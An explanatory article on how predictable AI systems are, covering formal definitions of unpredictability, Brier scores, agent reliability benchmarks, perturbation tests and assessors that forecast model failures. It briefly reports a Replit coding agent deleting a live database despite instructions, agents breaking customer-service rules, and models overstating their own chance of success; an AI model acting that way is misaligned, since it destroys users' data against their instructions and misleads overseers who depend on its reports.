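# How predictable AI systems are, and what determines whether their failures can be anticipated

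## What does it mean for an AI system's behaviour to be predictable?

An AI system is predictable to the extent that the best available predictor, given specified information and resources, can say in advance what the system will do or whether it will succeed. The predictor may be a person using the system, the company that built it, another program or the system itself. Predictability matters most where people act on a system's results without checking them all, because the damage there comes from failures nobody anticipated. An average test score helps little with anticipating these failures because it gives the share of tasks a system gets wrong but doesn't identify which ones.

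Policy researchers have studied this subject as "the predictability problem". In *Artificial Intelligence for National Security*, a report for the research centre CETaS, Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues (2022) defined predictability as the degree to which one can answer the question of what an AI system will do. They counted an outcome as unpredictable if no one could have foreseen it when the system went into service, even if it was correct or followed logically from the system's workings. They argued that even a system with no detectable design fault may produce results that are formally correct but unwanted and unforeseeable. For national security work, they recommended keeping this risk as low as reasonably practical and tolerating less of it in more important decisions.

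Most of the systems in question today are language models, programs that learn from large bodies of text to continue a text one token at a time. A token is often a short word or part of one. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities, a process called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how strongly sampling favours the most likely token. At zero the software always picks that token, and at higher settings it picks less likely ones more often. The same request can therefore get different answers on different attempts.

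Developers call a language model an agent when it is connected to tools that let it run code, search the web or edit files. Each step an agent takes changes the situation it faces at the next. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites an assistant from the coding company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to. Developers mostly judge models and agents by benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a known way of scoring the results. How well a benchmark score predicts a system's behaviour in use depends on distribution shift, the difference between the situations the system was trained or tested on and those it meets in use.

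### What there is to predict

People can try to predict an AI system's exact output, the kind of behaviour it will show, or whether the result will be correct or safe. Predicting a language model's exact output is seldom a sensible goal, because anyone who could do so would not need the model to write it. Predicting the kind of behaviour is less precise but often more useful, such as whether an assistant will refuse a request or whether an agent will ask before it deletes anything.

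*Predictable artificial intelligence*, a January 2026 journal article by Zhou, Casares and colleagues, from a group around the computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo, uses the word "validity" for any measurable outcome that people care about. This mainly means correctness and safety, but also includes fairness, energy use and response time. The article's recurring example is a self-driving car. Passengers cannot predict each movement of the wheel and have no reason to try, but they want to know before they set off whether the car will get them there safely. The article argues that forecasts of a system's full behaviour face far more aleatoric uncertainty than forecasts of its success. Aleatoric uncertainty is chance that no study can remove, such as another driver's sudden swerve, whereas epistemic uncertainty comes from missing information or weak models and can be reduced with more work.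 The argument is a judgement about typical cases, made without measurements, but it explains why the research concentrates on success and failure.

A system's output can also be easy to predict when its errors are not. If a program is meant to sort customer complaints into five departments but sends them all to the same one, anyone can predict its output. Predicting which complaints it will missort, however, requires working out which department each one belongs to, which is the job the program was supposed to do.

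### A definition relative to the predictor

Zhou and colleagues turn this into a formula for unpredictability, which they write as Q:

Q(p, E, F_b) = the minimum, over all predictors p̂ in F_b, of the expected value of S( p̂(V | i, s, u), v )

Here i is an instance (one request or one journey), s is the system and u is the user. E is the distribution of these three in the setting under study. V is validity, and v is its observed value, which in the simplest case is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The true probability of each outcome is p, and p̂ is a predictor's estimate of it. F_b is a family of predictors that have the same budget b, which may limit their data, computing power, memory or number of features. S is a scoring rule that penalises the gap between forecast and outcome, chosen so that only forecasting the true probability minimises the expected penalty. Q is the lowest expected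 forecasting loss that any predictor in the family can reach.

The definition includes the family F_b, so predictability is always relative to a predictor. Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with six imaginary self-driving cars, each of which completes 62.5% of its journeys properly. One car's success depends almost wholly on how winding the road is, and another's on fog, so a simple statistical model with one feature forecasts either of them well. Two more need both features. For the last two, small models of this type forecast poorly whichever of the features they use. An earlier preprint, *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), explains that some things look unpredictable until somebody finds a new method or thinks harder about them. The claim that a system is unpredictable is therefore incomplete without stating for whom, with what information and over which requests. A failed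 attempt at prediction also proves rather little, because the best predictor tried so far gives only an upper bound on Q, and somebody may later find a better predictor.

Some authors use the word "predictability" more narrowly. For Rabanser and colleagues, it means whether the system can recognise when it is likely to fail. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) uses a similar criterion, whether a system is correct when it is confident. In the formula's terms, this is a family with one member, the system's own stated confidence. A system can do badly on that test and still be easy for an outsider to predict.

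### Two assistants, each right 70% of the time

S is usually the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. The average of S over many forecasts is the Brier score, and a lower score is better.

Two assistants might each answer 70% of requests correctly but fail in different ways. One fails on every request that contains a long table, and on no other. The second has a 30% chance of failing on any request, whatever it contains. Rabanser and colleagues criticise accuracy scores for not distinguishing an agent that fails only on certain tasks from one that fails equally often but on any task.

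The Brier score can distinguish the two assistants. For the assistant that fails on long tables, a predictor that checks for one forecasts 0 when it finds one and 1 otherwise. Every forecast is correct, so the score is 0. For the random assistant, nothing in the request helps, so the best available forecast is 0.7 every time. The squared error is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 on requests that succeed and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 on those that fail, so the average is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Any other constant forecast f does worse, at 0.21 + (f − 0.7)². Forecasting 1 every time, for example, scores 0.30. Zhou and colleagues get the same 0.21 for a biased coin. More computing power does not lower this score, because the remaining error comes from chance.

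Now suppose the user has never noticed that the first assistant fails on long tables. The user's best forecast is then 0.7 every time, and the first assistant also scores 0.21. If the user spots half of the long tables, with no false alarms, the score falls to about 0.12. The assistant is the same in all these cases.

An assistant that is always wrong also scores 0, since a forecast of 0 is right every time. So a low Brier score doesn't by itself show that an assistant is good. Comparing scores between systems of different accuracy can also mislead. An assistant that fails at random on 1% of requests scores 0.0099, which is close to perfect, although nobody can foresee which requests it will fail on. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for predictors of language models' success, therefore also reports a rescaled version devised by the statistician Robert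 Winkler. On this version, a perfect forecaster gets 1 and one who always forecasts the system's average success rate gets 0.

Predictability also depends on how many requests are considered together. Over a thousand requests, the random assistant will nearly always get between 655 and 745 right. That may be predictable enough for a firm that only has to budget for refunds, but it isn't for somebody who is about to act on one answer.

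### Determinism, consistency, explanation and good behaviour

A deterministic system always gives the same output for the same input, but that output may still be very hard to anticipate. A hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters that serves as its fingerprint, is deterministic, yet changing one letter in the file alters the fingerprint beyond recognition. The only way to learn the result is to run the function. The function is therefore perfectly predictable for a family of predictors allowed enough computation to run it, and close to hopeless for any other family. Zhou and colleagues argue more generally that if every computable predictor is allowed, a deterministic system's unpredictability can approach zero given enough data and time, but that searching for the perfect predictor is intractable in practice.

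If a language model's software and settings make it fully deterministic, running a second copy on the same input will produce its answer in advance. This takes as much computation as running the original, and someone still has to check whether the answer is right. Predicting an agent's behaviour this way also requires reproducing the files, websites and people it will deal with.

Mind Matters (2019), a news site, published a stronger claim based on two ideas from computing theory. Rice's theorem shows that no method can decide, for every possible program, whether the program will show a given non-trivial behaviour. Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility is that some complex behaviour can be discovered only by running the program. Both ideas bear on whether a universal guarantee is possible, but neither prevents a good probabilistic forecast about one particular system on the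 requests it usually gets, which is all the definition above requires.

Randomness does not always prevent prediction. A model sampled at a high temperature may word its answer to an arithmetic question differently each time and still always get it right.

Consistency is the degree to which a system does the same thing when a task is repeated. The assistant that fails on tables is perfectly consistent, but its behaviour was about as surprising as it could be to the user who had not noticed the tables. Consistency therefore doesn't guarantee predictability, but inconsistency limits it. If the same request succeeds on one attempt and fails on the next, no forecast from the request alone can bring the loss to zero.

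Explanation usually comes after the event. When a delivery robot fails to deliver a parcel, researchers in explainable AI, the field that tries to give reasons for a system's decisions, ask what led to the failure, whereas Zhou and colleagues ask whether anyone could have anticipated it. The program that sends every complaint to one department is as easy to explain as any software, but predicting which complaints it will send to the wrong place is as hard as sorting them correctly. Conversely, someone who knows only that long tables cause trouble can predict the first assistant's failures without knowing why they happen.

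Predictability is also distinct from alignment, which is the extent to which a system pursues what people want of it. In Zhou and colleagues' complaint-sorting example, a program that always picks the right department and a program that always picks a wrong one are both perfectly predictable. A system that reliably carries out harmful requests would be predictable too. Pacchiardi and colleagues had to account for this when designing their benchmark, because if they ranked systems only by how well a predictor forecast their scores, a model that always fails would come first.

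### The safe operating range

Predictability is useful because it lets people identify a system's safe operating range, the conditions under which they can reliably predict that it will work. Zhou and colleagues call this range the validity envelope and define it as the largest part of E in which average validity is at least some level ω and the forecasting loss is at most some level σ. Both conditions are necessary. An assistant that is always wrong has no forecasting loss but never reaches ω. An assistant that is right 90% of the time, with its failures scattered at random, has a loss of 0.09 in every part of E, so it has no safe operating range for anyone who requires a lower loss.

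Pacchiardi and colleagues compare two driving systems. The first always detects pedestrians by day but often misses them at night. The second does better on average, but its failures follow no pattern. They judge the first to be safer because its driver can take over after dark, while the second's driver never knows when to take over. In their schematic question-answering example, one system has an accuracy of 0.66 and its predictor has a Brier score of 0.132, where lower is better. The other system has an accuracy of 0.5, but its predictor scores 0.029. Users who can tolerate errors in 1%, 5% or 10% of the answers they accept can accept more answers with the less accurate system and its predictor.

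Whether the less accurate system is the better choice for a job depends on costs. Suppose a thousand requests come in, and they can go to the 70% assistant, which fails on long tables, or to a 90% assistant that fails at random. With the first, staff handle the 300 requests that have long tables, and the assistant answers the other 700 without an error. With the second, a hundred errors are scattered among the thousand answers. If the only way to check an answer is to do the work again, the 70% assistant is cheaper when an undetected error costs more than three times as much as handling a request by hand. If errors cost less than that, the 90% assistant is cheaper. It can also be cheaper when errors cost more, provided that checking an answer costs less than about a fifth as much as doing the work, because staff can then check every answer and redo the hundred that are wrong.

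Real systems rarely fail along a boundary as clear as "long tables", but even a rough boundary helps. Zhou and colleagues report an experiment in which GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, reformatted messy data. A small separate model estimated GPT-3's chance of success on each task beforehand, and the researchers withheld every task with an estimate below 1%. This avoided 46% of the failures and lost 1.5% of the correct answers. Of the remaining answers, 69.2% were correct, up from 55.2% without the filter. Nearly a third were still wrong, so the accepted tasks were far from a safe operating range in any strict sense. A stricter cut-off would have removed more errors but also more correct answers.

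A range of this kind also depends on E, the mix of requests used to establish it. If customers start sending photographs of tables instead of typed ones, last year's rule may not cover them, and a user who relies on it will confidently predict success and be wrong.

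## How is predictability measured, and how do current systems score?

Researchers usually measure an AI system's predictability in two ways. They give it the same task several times to see whether the result changes, and they compare its stated confidence with its actual results. Rabanser and colleagues did both with 15 models in a study for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. They also reworded the tasks and made some of the models' tools fail. Most of their measures are simple enough to check by hand.

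### Repeated runs

Outcome consistency measures whether an agent gets the same result, success or failure, each time it attempts a task:

C_out = the mean, over all tasks, of (2p̂ − 1)²

Here p̂ is the share of runs on one task that succeed. An agent that succeeds in all five of its runs scores 1 on the task, and so does an agent that fails all five, because in both cases the result never changes. Four successes out of five give (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36, and three give 0.04.

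The first version of this formula wrongly gave a score of 0 to every task with mixed results. The team corrected it after four readers pointed out the error, according to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard. *New Paper*, the team's announcement of the preprint, gave consistency scores of 30% to 75%, but those used the old formula and aren't comparable with the current ones. Using only five runs can also make an erratic agent look more consistent than it is. If an agent has an even chance of success on every task, its true consistency is 0, but five runs can't split evenly, and its expected score is 0.2.

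Two other measures show why consistency matters. Pass@k is the chance of succeeding at least once in k runs, and pass^k is the chance of succeeding every time. For a task with an 80% success rate and five runs, pass@k is 1 − 0.2⁵, or over 99.9%, and pass^k is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Pass@k suits a programmer who can try several versions of some code and keep the one that works, while pass^k suits an airline whose agent has to apply the refund policy correctly for every customer. If an agent always succeeds on the same 80% of tasks and always fails on the rest, both measures come to 80% across the full set of tasks.

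An agent can also reach the same result by different routes, and the study has two scores for this. One compares how often each type of action occurs in two runs, and the other compares the order of the actions. Suppose an agent searches, opens a file, calculates and answers in one run, but calculates before opening the file in the next. The mix of actions is identical, so the first score is 1. Turning one sequence into the other takes two changes in four steps, so the second score is 0.5. Another score measures how much resources such as cost and time vary between runs. If the standard deviation is half the average, the score is e^(−0.5), or about 0.61.

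### Stated confidence

Calibration is the match between an agent's stated confidence and how often it succeeds. To measure it, the researchers sort the results into ten groups by confidence and calculate:

P_cal = 1 − the sum, over all groups, of (n_b / N) × |ȳ_b − c̄_b|

In this formula, n_b is the number of results in a group, N is the total number of results, ȳ_b is the group's success rate and c̄_b is its average confidence. Suppose an agent reports 90% confidence on 60 tasks and gets 75% right, and reports 60% confidence on another 40 and gets 50% right. The gaps between confidence and success rate are 0.15 and 0.10. Their average, weighted by group size, is 0.13, and subtracting this from 1 gives a calibration score of 0.87.

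Discrimination is how well the confidence scores separate successes from failures. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen failure. If an agent reports 90%, 80% and 60% on three successes and 70% and 50% on two failures, the success has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Princeton's *Methodology* page counts a tie as half, which makes 0.5 the level of chance.

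A system can be perfectly calibrated and still give no warning of any particular failure. If it reports 70% confidence after every task and gets 70% of them right, its calibration score is 1, but its AUROC is only 0.5 because its successes and failures all get the same confidence. Its user can expect about 30 failures in a hundred tasks but can't tell which ones they will be. A badly calibrated system can still separate its successes from its failures. If it succeeds most of the time but reports 40% confidence whenever it succeeds and 20% whenever it fails, a user who notices the pattern can accept everything above 30% and never be wrong.

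The Brier score reflects both properties. Rabanser and colleagues subtract it from one, so that higher is better, and use the result alone as their overall score for predictability. The system that always reports 70% gets 0.79.

### Fifteen models on two benchmarks

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released the 15 models between March 2024 and May 2026. The first benchmark, GAIA, has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning, and each has one short correct answer. In the second, τ-bench, the agent handles customer service for an airline by talking to a simulated customer and changing bookings in a database. It succeeds only if the database ends in the correct state. An earlier audit had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the study used the other 26.

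Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers set the temperature to zero where they could, to remove deliberate randomness. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. In separate tests, they used GPT-4o to write five paraphrases of each task in the style of real users, with typos and abbreviations. They also injected faults such as timeouts into 20% of tool calls, and changed field names and date formats. The robustness score for each kind of change is accuracy with the change divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1. For example, an agent whose accuracy falls from 80% to 68% when the tasks are paraphrased scores 0.85.

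The table compares two OpenAI models, GPT-5.2 (December 2025) and GPT-5.5 (April 2026). Higher is better in every row. The GAIA scores come from Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, and the τ-bench scores come from Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

| Measure | GPT-5.2, GAIA | GPT-5.5, GAIA | GPT-5.2, τ-bench | GPT-5.5, τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
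| Accuracy | 33.2% | 62.8% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Calibration | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Discrimination (AUROC) | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| One minus Brier score | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Robustness to paraphrase | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 1.00 |

On GAIA, accuracy nearly doubled between the two models while outcome consistency hardly moved.

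### Consistency stayed low

Across the 15 agents, outcome consistency on GAIA ranged from 0.58 to 0.84. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that agents that can solve a task often succeed on some attempts and fail on others. They suggest that consistent behaviour is easier on τ-bench because it allows only a limited set of actions, whereas in GAIA agents work on the open web.

Agents were also more consistent across runs in which actions they took than in the order they took them. On GAIA, scores ranged from 0.71 to 0.90 for the mix of actions and from 0.53 to 0.79 for their order. The paper interprets this gap as a limit in the agents' planning. But part of the gap comes from the measures themselves, because two runs with the same steps in the same order must also have the same mix, while two runs with the same mix can differ in order.

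Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. The authors suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to solve a problem. They did not test this, and at least two other explanations are possible.

Low accuracy is one reason an agent can score high on consistency. The least accurate agent on GAIA, at 12.9%, shares the top consistency score of 0.84, mostly because it nearly always fails. An agent with that accuracy can't score below 0.55, however its successes are spread, whereas GPT-5.5's accuracy would allow a score below 0.1. The paper's metrics were intended to be independent of accuracy, but this one partly depends on it.

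The other is temperature, which users cannot set on reasoning models, the models that work through a problem at length before answering. The six models the study classes as reasoning models therefore ran on their makers' default settings, which may have added variation that was absent from the models run at temperature zero. None of the six is in the study's group of small, "efficient" models.

### Calibration improved more than discrimination

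Early models often reported high confidence on tasks they had failed. Recent models are better calibrated, especially Anthropic's Claude models, and the best calibration score on GAIA is 0.97. On τ-bench, though, Rabanser and colleagues found every agent severely overconfident, with modest improvements only in the newer Claude models.

Discrimination has not improved noticeably on GAIA, and it has got worse in some of the newest models. The most accurate agent, at 79.2%, has the lowest AUROC, 0.57, so its confidence is almost no help in identifying which of its answers are wrong. The agent that gets only 12.9% right has an AUROC of 0.73.

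On τ-bench the average trend is upwards, as it is for the two OpenAI models in the table, but the evidence is limited. An agent that succeeds four times in five fails the equivalent of only about five of the 26 tasks, so a few changed results can shift its AUROC substantially. The study also tested whether users could raise accuracy by discarding the answers with the lowest confidence. For most models on τ-bench, this worked no better than discarding answers at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 showed a modest benefit.

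The Brier scores look better than they are, because an agent can score well by reporting the same confidence on every task. An agent that succeeds on 79.5% of tasks and always reports 79.5% confidence would get 0.837 on the study's version of the score. GPT-5.5 got 0.844 on τ-bench, which is barely higher. GPT-5.2 got 0.695 there, but would have got 0.761 by always reporting its own success rate. On GAIA, the same calculation puts only two of the 15 agents clearly ahead of a constant forecast. GPT-5.5 is one of them, and GPT-5.2 matches the constant forecast. The comparison is slightly unfair to the agents, because nobody knows the success rate until the test is over, but a constant forecast is still a low bar.

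### Rewording did more damage than faults

Most agents handled broken tools well. On GAIA, 14 of the 15 kept at least 95% of their normal accuracy when the researchers injected faults. The exception, GPT-5.2, kept 62%. Changes to data formats also did little harm. Paraphrasing did more, and its effect varied widely, with scores from 0.66 to 1.00. The researchers find it odd that agents handle technical failures better than changes in wording. An agent's success on one phrasing of a request may be a poor predictor of its success on another.

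The fault test was milder than its 20% fault rate suggests. In the paper's pseudocode, the testing software retries each failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. All three retries fail about a tenth of the time (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), so only about 2% of all calls would reach the agent as failures. This may explain much of the difference between the results for faults and paraphrases.

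The study also scores safety, meaning how often an agent breaks a rule and how much harm that could do, with GPT-4o as the judge. Recent models broke fewer rules, and GPT-5.5 broke none on 93.6% of its τ-bench tasks. The most common violation on τ-bench was charging or refunding the wrong amount. The overall reliability score excludes safety because an average could hide a rare disaster.

That overall score is the average of consistency, predictability and robustness. Across both benchmarks it ranges from 0.69 to 0.87, while accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of large gains in capability brought only small gains in reliability. The separate measures support this for consistency, and for discrimination on GAIA. The overall score is weaker evidence because robustness, which is a third of it, was already near its maximum in most of the older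 models and had little room to rise.

### What the study's design can establish

Rabanser and colleagues measure predictability only through the system's own confidence. Their low discrimination scores therefore don't rule out that an outside predictor, such as a small program trained on past results, could do better.

They also collect that confidence only after the agent has finished. That is early enough to withhold a doubtful answer, but a customer service agent may already have issued a refund. Deciding whether to give an agent a task requires a forecast before it starts, which has to be tested separately.

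The paper uses this method because ordinary customers of these companies can't see a model's internal probabilities, and because a separately trained predictor needs labelled examples. That is a fair reason to measure what customers can get, but the wording of the question may still affect the result, because it tells the agent to consider whether it met any errors and describes what each range of numbers means. If the agent's reply contains no usable number, the software substitutes a score based on the number of errors during the run.

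The team also ran each benchmark with only one agent set-up, the software that gives the model its tools and passes its actions on. The same models could produce different results with another set-up. In the team's own code, for example, a missing component made agents fail on every GAIA task with an Excel file. These failures would have been consistent, but the model didn't cause them. Agents could also find the answers to GAIA questions in a file on the test machine or on websites that host copies of the benchmark. The team blocked access to these sources before the final version.

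Mistakes in a benchmark's answer key also distort calibration scores. If an agent solves a task and reports high confidence, but the key is wrong, the result counts as an overconfident failure. Calibration scores on τ-bench rose when the researchers removed the faulty tasks, so those tasks caused some of the overconfidence measured on the full set.

The two benchmarks together have 191 tasks, all of them either short-answer questions or airline bookings. The paper acknowledges that these cover only a narrow range of what agents do.

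### How much stress before a model fails?

Rabanser and colleagues tested each kind of change at a single strength. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, August 2026) raised the strength step by step to find where performance breaks down. It turned just 100 school maths problems into 4,473 tests. Six kinds of change left the correct answer as it was: paraphrase, typing errors, altered layout, irrelevant sentences, extra background and conflicting instructions. The seventh made the question unanswerable, so the right response was to decline or point out the problem.

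The study has five levels, and a model's collapse point is the first one where its accuracy falls below 80% of its accuracy on the original problems. GPT-4o mini got 89.3% of the originals right, so its collapse point is the first level where its accuracy is below 71.4%. A second measure, stability, is accuracy with each test weighted by how much of its text was changed. If a model gets one test right with 10% of its text changed and another wrong with 40% changed, its accuracy is 0.5, but its stability is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.4) = 0.2.

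Golsefid tested four models, all small or well behind the current frontier. OpenAI's o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash never collapsed under paraphrase, typing errors, layout changes, irrelevant sentences or extra background. GPT-4o mini collapsed at the first level of irrelevant sentences, and Microsoft's Phi-4 mini at the second level of typing errors. All four collapsed under conflicting instructions, though the two stronger models did so only at the highest level. Users need this kind of information to work out a safe operating range.

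The models responded properly to 92% to 95% of problems that lacked essential information. Phi-4 mini flagged 47% of impossible premises, but the models from OpenAI and Google flagged only 7% to 8% and calculated a numerical answer for the rest. Anyone who can recognise an impossible premise can easily forecast failures this regular.

These results come from one school subject, and the many versions of each problem are not independent. There were only 389 unanswerable questions, or about 78 of each type. GPT-4o mini, one of the four models tested, graded the responses to these questions, and Golsefid leaves a comparison with human grading to future work.

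## Can users, other models or the system itself tell where it will fail?

Before an AI system starts a task, the user, a second model trained on the system's past results, or the system itself can try to predict whether it will fail. Researchers have tested all three, but rarely on the same tasks, so the scores are often not directly comparable.

### What users infer from a few answers

People tend to judge a system's abilities as they would judge another person's. A student who can solve differential equations can almost certainly add fractions, because schools teach fractions first. Exam designers use the same idea in item response theory, which places people and questions on a single scale. In its simplest version, a person of ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly with this probability:

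P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

Someone with a 50% chance on a hard question (θ = b) has an 88% chance on a question two units easier and 98% on one four units easier. If the formula holds, success on a hard problem is good evidence of success on every easier one.

This inference is much weaker for language models. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, September 2024) tested several families of models on tasks whose difficulty for people was known. Questions that were easier for people were generally easier for the models too. But even among easy tasks, there was no range of difficulty in which users could safely rely on the larger models or those tuned to follow instructions. The models tested are now several generations old.

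Part of the explanation is that a question can be hard or easy for reasons unrelated to the skill it seems to test. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) describe three such reasons in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. A model may have memorised a well-known problem from its training data, or it may guess the right answer to a multiple-choice question. A question may also combine many simple steps, each with a small chance of error. If a model gets a simple addition right 97% of the time, it gets ten in a row right only 74% of the time. A model may therefore be more likely to solve a famous olympiad problem than to get a whole page of sums right.

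*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with low, medium and high reasoning settings, on questions from American school maths competitions. Each question had a difficulty score calculated from students' results. At every setting, these scores predicted the model's failures less well than a predictor that read the model's internal activations. The correlation between the students' difficulty scores and the predictor's difficulty estimates also fell, from about 0.65 at the low setting to about 0.45 at the high one. The study covers one model and one kind of question, but it suggests that extra reasoning makes human difficulty a poorer guide to where the model will fail.

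For *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan collected 19,000 examples, across 79 tasks, of people judging where else a model would succeed after seeing what it got right or wrong. People generalised consistently enough that a language-processing program could predict their judgements, but the models' performance did not always match those judgements. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them.

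A user can do worse with a stronger model if they overestimate it. Suppose a user gains $1 from a right answer and loses $9 from a wrong one, so using a model pays only if it is right more than 90% of the time. A strong model is right on 80% of tasks, but the user sees its most impressive answers and believes it is right on 95% of them. The user gives it every task and loses $1 per task on average. A weak model is obviously poor, so the user gives it only spelling tasks, where it is right 98% of the time, and gains an average of 80 cents per task.

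People also do poorly in direct tests of their forecasts. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a 2024 online challenge by the researcher Nicholas Carlini, in which people forecast GPT-4's success barely better than guessing. They also cite a 2025 study by Steyvers and colleagues, which found that reading a model's explanation of a statement did not help people judge reliably whether the statement was correct.

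Experience with a system doesn't necessarily help users predict its failures, because the people in Vafa and colleagues' study made their mistaken inferences after seeing the model's answers. A few answers provide little evidence, and users tend to interpret them as they would a person's. A long record of successes and failures is better evidence, and a second model can learn from it.

### A second model trained on past results

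In AI research, an assessor is a model that forecasts another system's success. One of the most thoroughly tested is part of ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), a method described in a 2025 preprint by Zhou and colleagues. *Nature* published the study in 2026, according to AlphaGalileo's *ADeLe predicts the success of AI*, but the figures here come from the preprint.

The method starts with 18 rubrics, each of which rates a question from 0 to 5 or more on how much it demands of one thing. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover branches of knowledge, and two cover how unusual the question is and how much work it involves. A separate score from 0 to 100 rates how hard the answer is to guess. In a well-known psychology test, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it while Sally is away, and the question is where Sally will look for it. That question might rate 4 for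 understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

A language model applies the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. The system under study answers the same questions, and an automatic grader marks the answers. This produces a table with 19 numbers and one outcome, success or failure, for each question. A random forest then learns from this table. It averages the forecasts of many decision trees, each of which sorts questions by tests such as whether the logical demand is above 3. For a new question, the language model applies the rubrics and the forest turns the ratings into a probability of success.

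The ratings can also explain a forecast. ADeLe defines a system's ability on each scale as the demand level at which it succeeds half the time. If a system's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, the system will probably fail because its ability on the second scale is too low.

The researchers tested the forest on 15 language models and compared it with two other assessors. One was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned to predict success from the question's text. The other was a random forest that used text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. They tested each assessor on new questions from tasks in its training data, then on tasks absent from that data, and finally on benchmarks absent from it. The table gives the average AUROC, weighted toward the more accurate models. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1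 is perfect.

| Assessor | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.747 |
| Fine-tuned Llama | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.692 |
| Text embeddings | 0.805 | 0.740 | 0.480 |

The choice of method makes little difference on familiar tasks but a large one on new benchmarks. There, the embeddings forest scored about 0.4 for GPT-4o, which is worse than guessing, so the patterns it had learned were misleading. The demand ratings still scored 0.83, down from 0.88 on familiar tasks.

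Their AUROC fell more on reasoning models. For OpenAI's o1, the most accurate of the 15 models, it fell from 0.85 to 0.71. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the training questions covered too few combinations of demands and included too few questions hard enough to make the best models fail. They did not test whether adding such questions would help, which is a serious gap because current systems are far more capable than o1.

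To see roughly what these scores mean in practice, suppose a system gets 700 of 1,000 requests right, the user is willing to give up 10% of those correct answers, and the assessor's scores for successes and failures follow bell curves of equal width. With an AUROC of 0.84, the user can avoid about 55% of the failures, and 82% of the remaining answers are right. With an AUROC of 0.75, those figures fall to about 37% and 77%. Both are real improvements on the original 70%, but neither is close to accurate enough for a job where few errors are acceptable.

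Pacchiardi and colleagues got much weaker results with PredictaBoard. They paired each of 41 language models with 12 simple assessors that used the text of the question. The assessors were trained on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions, and tested on other MMLU-Pro questions and an unfamiliar benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard. Even on MMLU-Pro, most pairs scored close to chance, and only a few had an AUROC near 0.7. The best pairs could accept a good share of questions if users required 80% accuracy, but that share dropped sharply at 90%, and above 95% it was close to zero for every pair. Results on BIG-Bench Hard were lower still.

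The assessors' inputs explain only part of this difference, because the embeddings forest in the ADeLe study also did well on familiar tasks. The mix of questions probably explains much of the rest. ADeLe's 63 tasks range from easy to very hard, so an assessor can score well by recognising a question's task type. MMLU-Pro is more uniform, so an assessor has to distinguish between similar questions. A company that uses a system for one narrow job faces a problem more like MMLU-Pro, so it shouldn't expect an assessor to match the average score on ADeLe.

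### The system's own forecast

Asking a system to predict its own failures requires no training set or second model. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 Python programming tasks. The models gave their forecasts first and attempted the tasks separately.

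Every model overestimated its success rate, but most did better than chance at separating the tasks they could solve from those they couldn't. Among Anthropic's Claude models, the more capable ones were less overconfident and tended to separate the tasks better, but most of them still scored lower on this ability, measured by AUROC, than several GPT and Llama models. The GPT and Llama families showed no trend with capability. The researchers turned off hidden reasoning for this test because a reasoning model could otherwise have solved the task before giving its forecast.

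In the second experiment, each model received nine programming contracts, one after another, and could accept or decline each one. Success earned $1 and failure cost $1. The tasks were chosen so that the model had a 50% chance of being able to solve each one. Accepting everything would earn nothing on average, while perfect foresight would earn 50 cents per contract offered. On the same bell-curve assumption as before, even a model with a weak AUROC of 0.65 would earn about 11 cents per contract offered by accepting only the half it was most confident about. The same model would earn nothing on average if it were so overconfident that it accepted every contract.

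The models could see the results of their earlier contracts. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half the offers, and its profits rose, although it became no better at predicting which tasks it could solve. GPT-4.1 barely changed its behaviour, and its profit stayed near zero. Every model kept predicting a success rate above 50%, despite failing about half the time. Barkan and colleagues found that the models' decisions were roughly rational given their own estimates, so the main problem was the estimates.

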